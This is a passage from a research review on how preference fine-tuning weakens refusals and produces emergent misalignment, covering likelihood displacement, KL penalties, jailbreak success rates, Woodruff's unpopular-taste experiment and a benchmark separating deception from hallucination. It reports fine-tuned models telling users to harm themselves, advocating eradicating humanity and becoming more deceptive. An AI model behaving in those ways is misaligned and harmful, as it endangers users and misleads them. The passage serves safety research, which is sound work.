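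| Model and new task | Supervised, model's own initial answers | Supervised, a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, academic questions | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, puzzles | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
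| Qwen 1.5B, academic questions | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, puzzles | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Reinforcement learning always moved the model least and did the least damage. But in four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the one that moved the model further did less damage. Reinforcement learning on puzzles also moved the Llama model further than either kind of supervised training on instructions, yet caused no loss. Each KL estimate comes from only 100 examples, and typical values vary so much between tasks that pooling them probably weakens the correlation. KL divergence seems to distinguish training methods that do little damage from those that do a lot, but it doesn't reliably rank two similar methods.

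Training on improbable answers doesn't easily explain why the models in the first supervised column forgot so much, since they learned only from correct answers they had written themselves. Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. In a simulation with simple probability curves, though, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the target moved further from where the model had started. On-policy training might therefore give less protection for a person whose preferred answers the model almost never writes.

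### Does the relationship hold for refusals?

*Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among its other tasks. It averaged the drops on these with the drops on tests of general ability, so the 0.52 is not a correlation between movement and safety loss alone. Refusals could follow movement more closely than knowledge does, or less closely.

Indirect evidence suggests that refusals are fragile. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned four models on new documents and found that the skills that consistently declined were maths, coding and following instructions, which had improved most after pre-training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 invented news stories lowered its maths score from 49.9% to 24.5%, slightly below the 27.4% it had scored before any instruction training. Its score on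 graduate science questions fell by only about 2 points. Models also learn to refuse after pre-training, so fine-tuning might weaken refusals in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

A theoretical result by Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, shows why movement alone can't settle the matter. They consider reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, under which the best possible model reweights the starting model's answers by $w = e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Their derivation implies that

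$$\text{change in the share of safe answers} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. If the reward is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change, however far the model moves. They also prove that the change can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of movement. Movement therefore limits the possible damage, while the relation between reward and safety determines how much of it occurs.

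A hypothetical model refuses 90% of harmful requests. Its answers to them are 80% short refusals, 10% long refusals, 2% short harmful answers and 8% long harmful answers. With $\beta = 1$, a reward of 1 for long answers lowers the refusal rate to 82%, while the same reward for short answers raises it to 94%. The effect on safety depends on which kind of answer tends to be harmful, not on how popular either preference is.

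The example assumes that the reward applies to harmful requests, but most people's preference data contain few of them. Cho and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning on maths and code kept or improved their safety on five benchmarks. Getting a sum right has little to do with refusing requests, but a preference for a warm or confident tone might strongly affect whether a model refuses.

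### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, and the lost probability can go to answers that nobody preferred. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and studied where the lost probability goes. In one test, they trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never". During training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

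This happens because a model represents words as lists of numbers. Suppose "No" is $(1, 0.2)$ and "Never" is $(1, -0.2)$, where the first number represents the negative meaning they share. If "No" is the preferred answer, DPO pushes the model along the difference between them, $(0, 0.4)$, where the shared meaning cancels out. A word at $(-1, 0.3)$, such as "Yes", has a larger dot product with that difference than "No" does (0.12 against 0.08), so it can gain more probability. When the two answers are more alike, more of their meaning cancels.

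Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmful prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had two safety-trained models each write two answers to a set of harmful prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

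The models had written all of these answers themselves, and the labels favoured refusal wherever the two answers differed on it. Safety can therefore erode seriously without unpopular preferences or answers from an outside source. The loss depended on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in a pair were. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it improved refusals less.

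Their similarity score tended to be higher when the rejected answer was longer than the preferred one. A person who likes short answers might therefore cause more displacement than a person who likes long ones. If most people liked long answers, this effect of length would look like an effect of distance from consensus.

Later work has confirmed the general problem but suggests that the remedy is less simple. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in Pythia-410M, a small model, the chosen and rejected answers could both become less likely while answers the model was already confident in became more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have attributed the problem to pairs of similar answers, although they measured similarity differently. It also notes that DPO tends to make models worse at maths, where few answers are correct. *Displacement-Resistant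 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes loss functions designed to avoid the fall in probability.

However, a model can still lose other abilities when training keeps the preferred answers likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preferences about company filings, with a supervised loss added to DPO. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the widening gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy hardly changed at extracting details from filings, but it fell by 3.5 points at writing tool commands and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. The sorting task required only a label, whereas most of the preference pairs favoured long analyses. The cause of the 30-point drop remains uncertain because Yuan did not run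 the training without the supervised loss. Yuan also did not test refusals.

### Six objectives on the same tasks

If the training method affects how far a model moves, changing the method should change the damage even on the same task. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tried five jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request to get around refusals. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the jailbreaks and over short and long training runs.

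| Method | What it does | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitates good answers | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | Compares good answers with unsafe ones | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | Combines imitation with such comparisons | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional | Marks examples as safe or unsafe | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | Adds requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
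| KL penalty | Penalises movement from the starting model | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The 95% confidence intervals are between ±1.0 and ±1.9 points, so outside maths the methods are hard to tell apart. In maths, ORPO did best and the KL penalty did worst. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that ORPO and the KL penalty were the methods that substantially reduced vulnerability in longer runs. The averages include short runs, in which the methods barely differed, so they could hide a benefit in longer runs. But they give little reason to expect that a KL penalty will generally protect refusals.

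Greater safety also came with lower accuracy. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, and 8.7% of attacks on it succeeded. The inoculated model solved 73.5%, and 9.3% of attacks on it succeeded.

The KL penalty looked much better on another measure, persona drift, which Vennemeyer and colleagues tested by asking whether models agreed with narcissistic, manipulative or callous statements. In runs of 400,000 tokens or more, agreement rose clearly after supervised training, DPO and inoculation, but did not change significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty. Scores for truthfulness and toxicity stayed mostly stable across methods. Limiting movement away from the starting model can evidently keep one kind of behaviour steady without making jailbreaks less effective.

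DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Those examples might explain ORPO's advantage in maths, although DPO had them too and did no better than supervised training. The experiment also varied the training method rather than the distance from the starting model, so it tests the KL account only indirectly.

### KL penalties and their cost

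A KL penalty adds $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model to the training loss. Developers commonly use one in reinforcement learning because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert notes that unrestrained training tends to over-optimize that proxy. It is less clear whether the penalty also prevents forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed it from their reinforcement learning and got much the same results, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found only a small effect in models that learn from images. On-policy training already keeps a model relatively close to its starting point, so adding a penalty may make little difference.

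The penalty could help more in supervised training, but the results there are uneven. The experiments with new documents used a fairly strong penalty ($\beta = 0.1$). The table shows results for the invented news stories, in percent.

| Model | News questions, no penalty → penalty | Maths before fine-tuning | Maths after, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.6 → 37.4 | 37.2 | 23.9 → 36.2 |
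| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 → 40.1 | 49.9 | 24.5 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 → 33.7 | 20.9 | 14.7 → 16.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 → 30.8 | 79.7 | 71.9 → 70.3 |

Only the smallest model kept nearly all of its maths ability, but it learned about 40% less from the news than it otherwise would have. Qwen3-8B learned less and lost slightly more of its maths ability.

In preference tuning, a uniform penalty should work well for people whose preferred answers are already likely under the starting model, but leave others with a model that has hardly adapted to them. Under the reweighting formula above, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that started at 50% rises to 88%, but one that started at 1% rises only to 7%. Raising the second answer to 88% would require lowering $\beta$ to about 0.15, which gives up much of the penalty's protection.

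Measuring the penalty on better-chosen prompts might reduce this drawback. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence measured on an earlier task limits how much of that task a model can forget. A penalty measured on the new task prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old. Keeping a model's answers about cooking close to the original model's therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers to harmful requests will also stay close.

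The divergence does limit changes in the refusal rate when it is measured on harmful requests. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate can change by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 over whole answers allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. A developer could penalise divergence on a set of harmful requests and leave the model freer to change its style elsewhere. The guarantee would cover only requests like those in the set, and a preference that relies on the same parameters as refusals would still be harder to learn.

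### Matching preferences for movement

The existing personalization data can't separate the effects of drift from the starting model and distance from consensus, since user 8 in PersonalLLM is furthest from both the starting model and the majority. A fair test would need to compare popular and unpopular preferences that move a model equally far from its starting point.

An experimenter could start with preference pairs that don't involve safety and whose two answers are about equally likely under the model. The pairs should also be matched for length and for how similar their two answers are, since both can affect displacement. One copy of the model would train on labels from people close to the majority, and another on labels from dissenters. The experimenter would save several versions of each copy during training and measure each version's KL divergence from the starting model on new prompts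 of the same kind, and its refusal rate on harmful requests.

If the two copies refuse equally often at the same KL divergence, drift from the starting model is enough to explain the loss. If the dissenters' copy refuses less often, the popularity of the preferences, or something correlated with it, has a separate effect.

If unpopular preferences erode safety because they require more movement from the starting model, comparing copies matched for movement will remove the effect that a developer cares about. The experimenter should therefore also compare copies that predict their own users' choices equally well. If dissenters' copies refuse less in this second comparison but not in the first, that would mean distance from consensus predicts safety loss in practice and that movement is the reason.

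## Unpopular preferences and broader misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmless but unpopular tastes can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found this in GPT-4.1, which is the most direct evidence that unpopularity itself might matter. The usual explanation is that people who profess such tastes tend to have other traits in common, and the model learns the whole character. This explanation doesn't involve competition between tasks or drift from the starting model. If it is right, the damage should depend on what kind of person holds a preference rather than how many people hold it, and later experiments mostly suggest that it does.

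### Emergent misalignment and its usual test

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

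Most later studies have copied the original test. The model answers eight open-ended questions many times, and a second language model acts as judge. The judge gives each answer one score from 0 to 100 for coherence and another for how well it fits human values. The misalignment rate is then

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{answers with coherence above 50 and alignment below 30}}{\text{answers with coherence above 50}}$$

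Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they elicited interesting behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The eight-question test is still useful for comparing models, but it probably overstates how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

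### Woodruff's experiment

Woodruff did the work during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute. It started from the observation that models already misaligned by training on other data, such as medical disinformation, lies and examples of cheating to get a high score, tended to express tastes in art, music or atmosphere that most people would find odd or ugly. Woodruff wanted to know whether training a model to express such tastes would also misalign it.

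The training set contains about 5,000 exchanges in which a user asks an open question about aesthetics and the assistant replies with an unpopular preference. In one, the assistant says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes how to make data of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested the preferences, which covered visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere. The answers were written as casual conversation, art criticism, diary entries and other styles, and their tone ranged from mild to controversial.

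After supervised fine-tuning on these exchanges, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the original test. Woodruff then trained the model on popular tastes, expressed in the same settings and with the same force, and found notably less misalignment. To check whether short, blunt answers were the cause, Woodruff made four more datasets with longer answers in which the assistant explained its taste, one for each combination of popular or unpopular tastes and strong or mild expression. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model.

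Controlling for length was a good precaution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice and then retrained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and to resist a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign the recovered model again.

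This is close to a controlled test of unpopularity, but it differs from preference fine-tuning. Language models judged how popular the tastes were, so there was no pool of annotators whose majority agreement could be measured. Woodruff took some of the tastes from models that were already misaligned and had Claude produce more, so they weren't a random sample of unpopular tastes and may have favoured ones with unpleasant associations. Unpopular tastes without those associations, such as a liking for unfashionable wallpaper, might cause less misalignment.

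The assistant also described these tastes as its own. A model trained on the choices of someone who likes short answers will write short answers, but it won't say that it likes them. This difference makes the result hard to apply to the personalization tax. A closer experiment would pair a popular and an unpopular answer to each question and train two copies of a model with DPO, so that the copies differed only in which answer was labelled as preferred.

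Another possible explanation is drift, the distance fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. A model that almost never praises out-of-tune recorders probably has to move further to learn to praise them than to learn to praise the Beatles. The popular and unpopular tastes match in setting and force, but the model may not have been equally likely to express them before training.

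### The inferred-character explanation

Pre-training documents come from many kinds of author, so a model predicts them better if it infers which kind is writing. Fine-tuning can make the training answers more likely by making the model write more like the sort of person who would give them, and that person's other habits then show up on other subjects.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of those of several characters. If the model updated the weight of each character $c$ by Bayes' rule after seeing training answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the new weights would be

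$$P(c \mid \text{data}) \propto P(c)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here is an invented example with three characters and five training answers, each expressing an unpopular taste:

| Character | Weight before | Chance of expressing an unpopular taste | Weight after five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 98.9% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| Harmless eccentric | 1% | 40% | 91% |
| Malicious provocateur | 0.1% | 40% | 9% |

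The training answers rule out the ordinary assistant but fit the eccentric and the provocateur equally well, so the provocateur keeps a tenth of the eccentric's weight. If the provocateur answers every question harmfully, the model will give harmful answers 9% of the time. But if provocateurs expressed unpopular tastes only 2% of the time, as the ordinary assistant does, the eccentric would take almost all the weight and the model would be odd but harmless. An unpopular taste therefore leads to broader misalignment only if it is also relatively common among malicious speakers.

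Real training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but some evidence supports the general idea. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on Woodruff's tastes and on bad medical advice. They extracted the internal direction associated with misaligned answers from each trained model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, as one would expect if both datasets brought out a similar character.

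It also seems possible to teach a model the tastes without most of the misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a method that adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to show the trait when the instruction is absent. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combined this method with extra training examples of self-reports while fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes. The combination was very effective against misalignment, and the model's tastes remained less mainstream than the original GPT-4.1's. The inferred-character explanation can account for this, because an instruction that asks for strange answers gives the model another reason to give them. The result is harder to explain if unpopular tastes are harmful in themselves.

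Readers of Woodruff's note suggested further tests. In one, the assistant would express its tastes sheepishly, as if it just happened to have them. In another, the user would ask for something most people dislike, so an unpopular answer would be cooperative. A third would set the conversation among fans of an obscure kind of music, where praising a pop star would be provocative. If the model infers a character, all three changes should reduce the harm while leaving the tastes as unpopular as before.

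### Interference and the easier solution

If interference between tasks caused the harm, fine-tuning would overwrite parameters that the model also uses for other things. The model would probably get worse at maths, give muddled answers and perhaps miss some refusals, but there would be no particular reason for it to start recommending violence or expressing a consistent political outlook. The inferred-character explanation predicts that the model's outlook would change coherently while its skills stayed largely intact.

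The two explanations can overlap, because training changes a model through gradients in either case. *Follow the Gradient* found that the gradients of insecure code examples align with those of unrelated harmful answers. A shared character could explain this alignment. If so, measuring a conflict between a taste and safety would show that the two are connected, but not why.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper by Soligo and colleagues, addresses why a model would change its whole character when a narrow change would fit the training data equally well. According to the summary in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), the broad change of persona is easier for the model to learn.

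A toy model shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model has two internal features that could make it favour strange answers. The general feature is active on every question with strength $g$, and the narrow feature is active only on questions about taste, with strength $n$. Training adjusts a weight on each, $w_g$ and $w_n$, so the push towards strangeness is $g w_g + n w_n$ on questions about taste and $g w_g$ on all others. If both weights start at zero and every training question is about taste, gradient descent raises them in proportion to $g$ and $n$. The share of the learned push that carries over to other subjects is then

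$$\frac{g^2}{g^2 + n^2}$$

This share is one half when the features are equally strong and 80% when the general one is twice as strong. The training data contain no other subjects, so nothing in them penalises the spillover. Adding ordinary answers on other subjects would penalise it and push $w_g$ back towards zero.

### Ideological generalisation

Graham and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn a coherent outlook from harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. The answers were dry, factually defensible and contained nothing a content filter would catch. They then asked about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and medicine, and had a language model score how far each answer leaned left or right.

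Right-leaning training moved the answers to the right by 0.19 on average on the study's scale, and left-leaning training moved them to the left by 0.17. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Maths scores on GSM8K stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Graham and colleagues call this pattern ideological generalisation. The reply about the astronomy club in the study by Zhao and colleagues may have been a mild case of it.

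The original model's answers shifted in the same direction when its prompt included five of the training examples, so the associations must already exist before fine-tuning. On subjects outside economics, though, fine-tuning usually moved the answers much further. It also produced more extreme statements. When asked open questions, such as what it thinks of a particular social group, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did.

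The researchers also trained models on 100 questions about music. In one version, the assistant answered as a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. That model gave extreme answers to 51% of the open questions about groups. Country music has a large American audience, so it is hard to attribute this result to an unpopular taste. However, the training answers conveyed much more about the speaker than a favourite genre, and the model could have inferred a character from those details.

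Commercial data can have similar effects. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant with a focus on diversity, moved it left by 0.15, nearly as far as the left-leaning economics did. In another test, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The facts stayed correct, but the new style made the model less honest on matters the training data didn't cover. It pushed back less against users with dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 instead of 0.74.

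Other findings from the experiment fit the character explanation less well. Training on right-leaning economics raised the average extremity of the model's answers from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views. A model that had taken on the character of a convinced conservative would be unlikely to become more open to both. Many of these prompts pushed the model towards an extreme answer, so training may have made it easier to lead.

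Models trained on right-leaning answers also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Supporting free markets is no reason to do either, so some of the generalisation probably comes from associations between words.

The effect was also weaker in other conditions. In the open model Gemma-3 12B, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning GPT-4.1 model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted in only two of ten subject areas. The toy model with two features roughly predicts this weakening, although the mixture didn't remove the effect completely.

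### Odd data without unpopular tastes

In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether any sufficiently odd dataset would have the same effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Woodruff's dataset of unpopular tastes and, separately, on 200 scatological answers modelled on an earlier experiment by Bostock. These answers were correct and harmless but mentioned things like manure or stool samples.

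Each model answered each of the eight standard questions 150 times. After training on tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on the scatological answers. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the scatological dataset was 25 times smaller. Unusual content may therefore cause much of the misalignment, whether or not it expresses an unpopular preference.

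The coherence filter removed about 24% of the answers from the model trained on tastes and 13% of those from the other model. That looks more like general damage to the model than a new character. Gupta and colleagues did not train a model on popular tastes or report a rate for the original model, so their experiment can't show how much of the 5.88% is due to the tastes being unpopular. They offer the two figures as a baseline for what harmless but unusual data can do, and leave the mechanism open.

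Changing how the tastes appear in the data also changes their effect. Li and colleagues rewrote them as code, so that the assistant wrote a function returning a sentence about its soft spot for recorder solos instead of saying it to the user. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as conversational advice. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5% across the three datasets. In the model trained on the tastes as code, the misalignment direction no longer resembled the one from medical advice (a cosine of about −0.12, down from 0.80).

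The tastes are just as unpopular in a function as in a conversation, so unpopularity can't be the whole cause. The character explanation fits better, since a line of text in a program gives little evidence about the person who wrote it. But Li and colleagues reject the idea that these models acquire a general evil persona. In 12 combinations of models and harmful datasets, prompts whose internal representations were closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with only −0.08 when the researchers instead told the original models to act evil.

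The correlations for the prompted models varied widely around that average, from −0.66 to +0.69. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the prompted and fine-tuned models behaved almost identically in this respect. The results are compatible with a villainous character that appears mainly in conversations resembling the training data, but they count against one that appears equally on every subject.

### How common the effect is

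Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns open models. They trained 12 models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, and repeated the training with a second random seed. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, instead of the eight standard questions. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one.

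Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both runs, and three others were misaligned in one of their two runs. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training before the misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is largely a product of training for too long.

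But the figure of two in 12 applies only to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early didn't prevent this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. They did not test aesthetic tastes. Insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas Woodruff found an effect of unpopular tastes in a model with 32 billion. The two studies used different tests, but this suggests that a size threshold for code doesn't apply to tastes.

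Woodruff's result could still depend on how long the model was trained. Comparing versions of the model saved during training would show whether it learns the tastes first and becomes misaligned later, as happened in most of the seven affected runs on code.

### Unpopular answers and harmful ones

A judge might mark an answer as misaligned for being strange rather than harmful. One of the eight standard questions is which historical figures the model would invite to a dinner party. A model that has learned to give unpopular answers might name a dictator for the same reason it praises recorder solos. The judge would presumably give that answer a low score, but the score would be a poor guide to whether the model would hurt anyone.

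The judge's instructions could make this worse. The prompt that Gupta and colleagues used opens with a concern that the model might be harmful, followed by a question about how well the answer fits human values. To see how much the scoring mattered, they rescored the same answers with different judges and rules. The choices included whether to count scores that fell exactly on a cut-off, and whether to use the judge's single most likely score or an average of the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities.

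| Judge and rule | Unpopular tastes | Scatological answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score, cut-offs excluded | 3.72% | 3.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, single score, cut-offs included | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, cut-offs excluded | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score, cut-offs included | 12.87% | 7.18% |

The rate for unpopular tastes more than triples between the first row and the last, although the answers are identical. The gap between the two datasets grows from about half a point to almost six. We can therefore conclude little from the difference between Woodruff's 15.9% and the 5.88% from Gupta and colleagues, who also used a much smaller model. Woodruff's comparison between popular and unpopular tastes is more reliable, as long as the judge treats strange but harmless answers fairly.

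One reader of Woodruff's note proposed a way to distinguish a model that has merely become contrary from one disposed to cause harm. Most people approve of telling someone to follow their passion when choosing a career, but there are good reasons to think this is poor advice. The contrary model should argue against it, while the harmful one should recommend it. Another reader replied that misaligned models answer some standard advice questions with objectively dangerous instructions. A judge's dislike of odd opinions can't explain such answers, but it could still inflate the overall rate of answers judged misaligned.

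Tests without a judge avoid the problem. Graham and colleagues repeated their experiment with forced choices between two options and found the same pattern across subjects. On an existing survey of political opinions, the shifts were small but in the expected directions, from 0.05 for the original model to 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. Woodruff's experiment could use a similar check, using questions where the harmful option is also the popular one.

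### Deception, hallucination and refusals

The usual misalignment rate combines different failures in one number. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that scores eight of them separately, using 3,202 prompts. The deception prompts mostly press a model to deny something it knows or has been told is true. For hallucination, the judge compares answers with known facts. The dangerous-content prompts are requests a model should refuse. Domingues and colleagues also measure general ability and the overall refusal rate, and exclude prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

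If $r$ is the rate of a failure before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the benchmark reports

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for failure that fine-tuning used up. A rise in deception from 60% to 77% gives 0.425, whereas a rise from zero to 17% gives only 0.17. This matters for deception because the original models already failed 46% to 70% of the time.

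The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, most of which contained wrong or harmful answers. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the models. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Refusal rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.643 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
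| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.275 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.083 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.032 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Honesty and refusals often did not decline together. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive, but it refused slightly more often and did not hallucinate more. A loss of skill can't easily explain this pattern, because the model's general ability didn't fall. Ministral-3-14B got worse on every measure, including general ability, so interference or damage is a more plausible explanation for its results. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left part of most layers untouched in its unusual architecture.

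The standard eight questions miss much of this. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight failures, most often deception. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar split with their own tests, in which 15 training runs on code damaged truthfulness or broader alignment but only five damaged both.

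Rao and colleagues also saw no strong effect when they tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly makes a model answer harmless questions in harmful ways and has little effect on how it responds to harmful requests. The table's figures for dangerous content suggest that the effect on harmful requests varies a great deal between models.

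Woodruff's tastes are in the EMERGE collection but not among the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues ran, so the 15.9% can't be divided into lies, false beliefs and bad advice. It is also weak evidence about refusals, because the standard questions are harmless and a model has no reason to refuse them.

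## Gradient projection as protection for safety

In gradient projection, a developer removes the part of a preference gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient before updating the model. In tests on data containing harmful examples, a method built on projection kept refusals almost intact with little loss in task performance. But those tests didn't include a comparison with simply giving safety more weight, which might have worked as well, and nobody appears to have tried projection on the preferences of people who disagree with the majority.

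### The projection rule

If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, projection subtracts from the preference gradient its component along the safety gradient:

$$g'_{\text{pref}} = g_{\text{pref}} - \frac{g_{\text{pref}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Otherwise the preference gradient stays as it is. The projected gradient is orthogonal to the safety gradient, so to first order, a step along it doesn't change the safety loss.

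The two-parameter model used earlier to illustrate conflict had $g_{\text{pref}} = (-2,-1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1,-1)$. Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of $g_{\text{safe}}$ is 2, so

$$g'_{\text{pref}} = (-2,-1) + \tfrac12(1,-1) = (-1.5,-1.5)$$

A step of size 0.1 along the original gradient raises the safety loss by 0.125. The same step along the projected gradient raises it by only 0.0225, and this increase comes from curvature. The preference loss falls by 0.4275 instead of 0.475, so the projected step keeps 90% of the progress on the preference.

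Projection keeps a share $1 - \cos^2$ of the first-order progress, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the gradients. At a cosine of −0.16, the strongest conflict that Yi and colleagues measured with entirely harmful data, it keeps 97%. At −0.9 it keeps 19%, and at −1 it keeps none.

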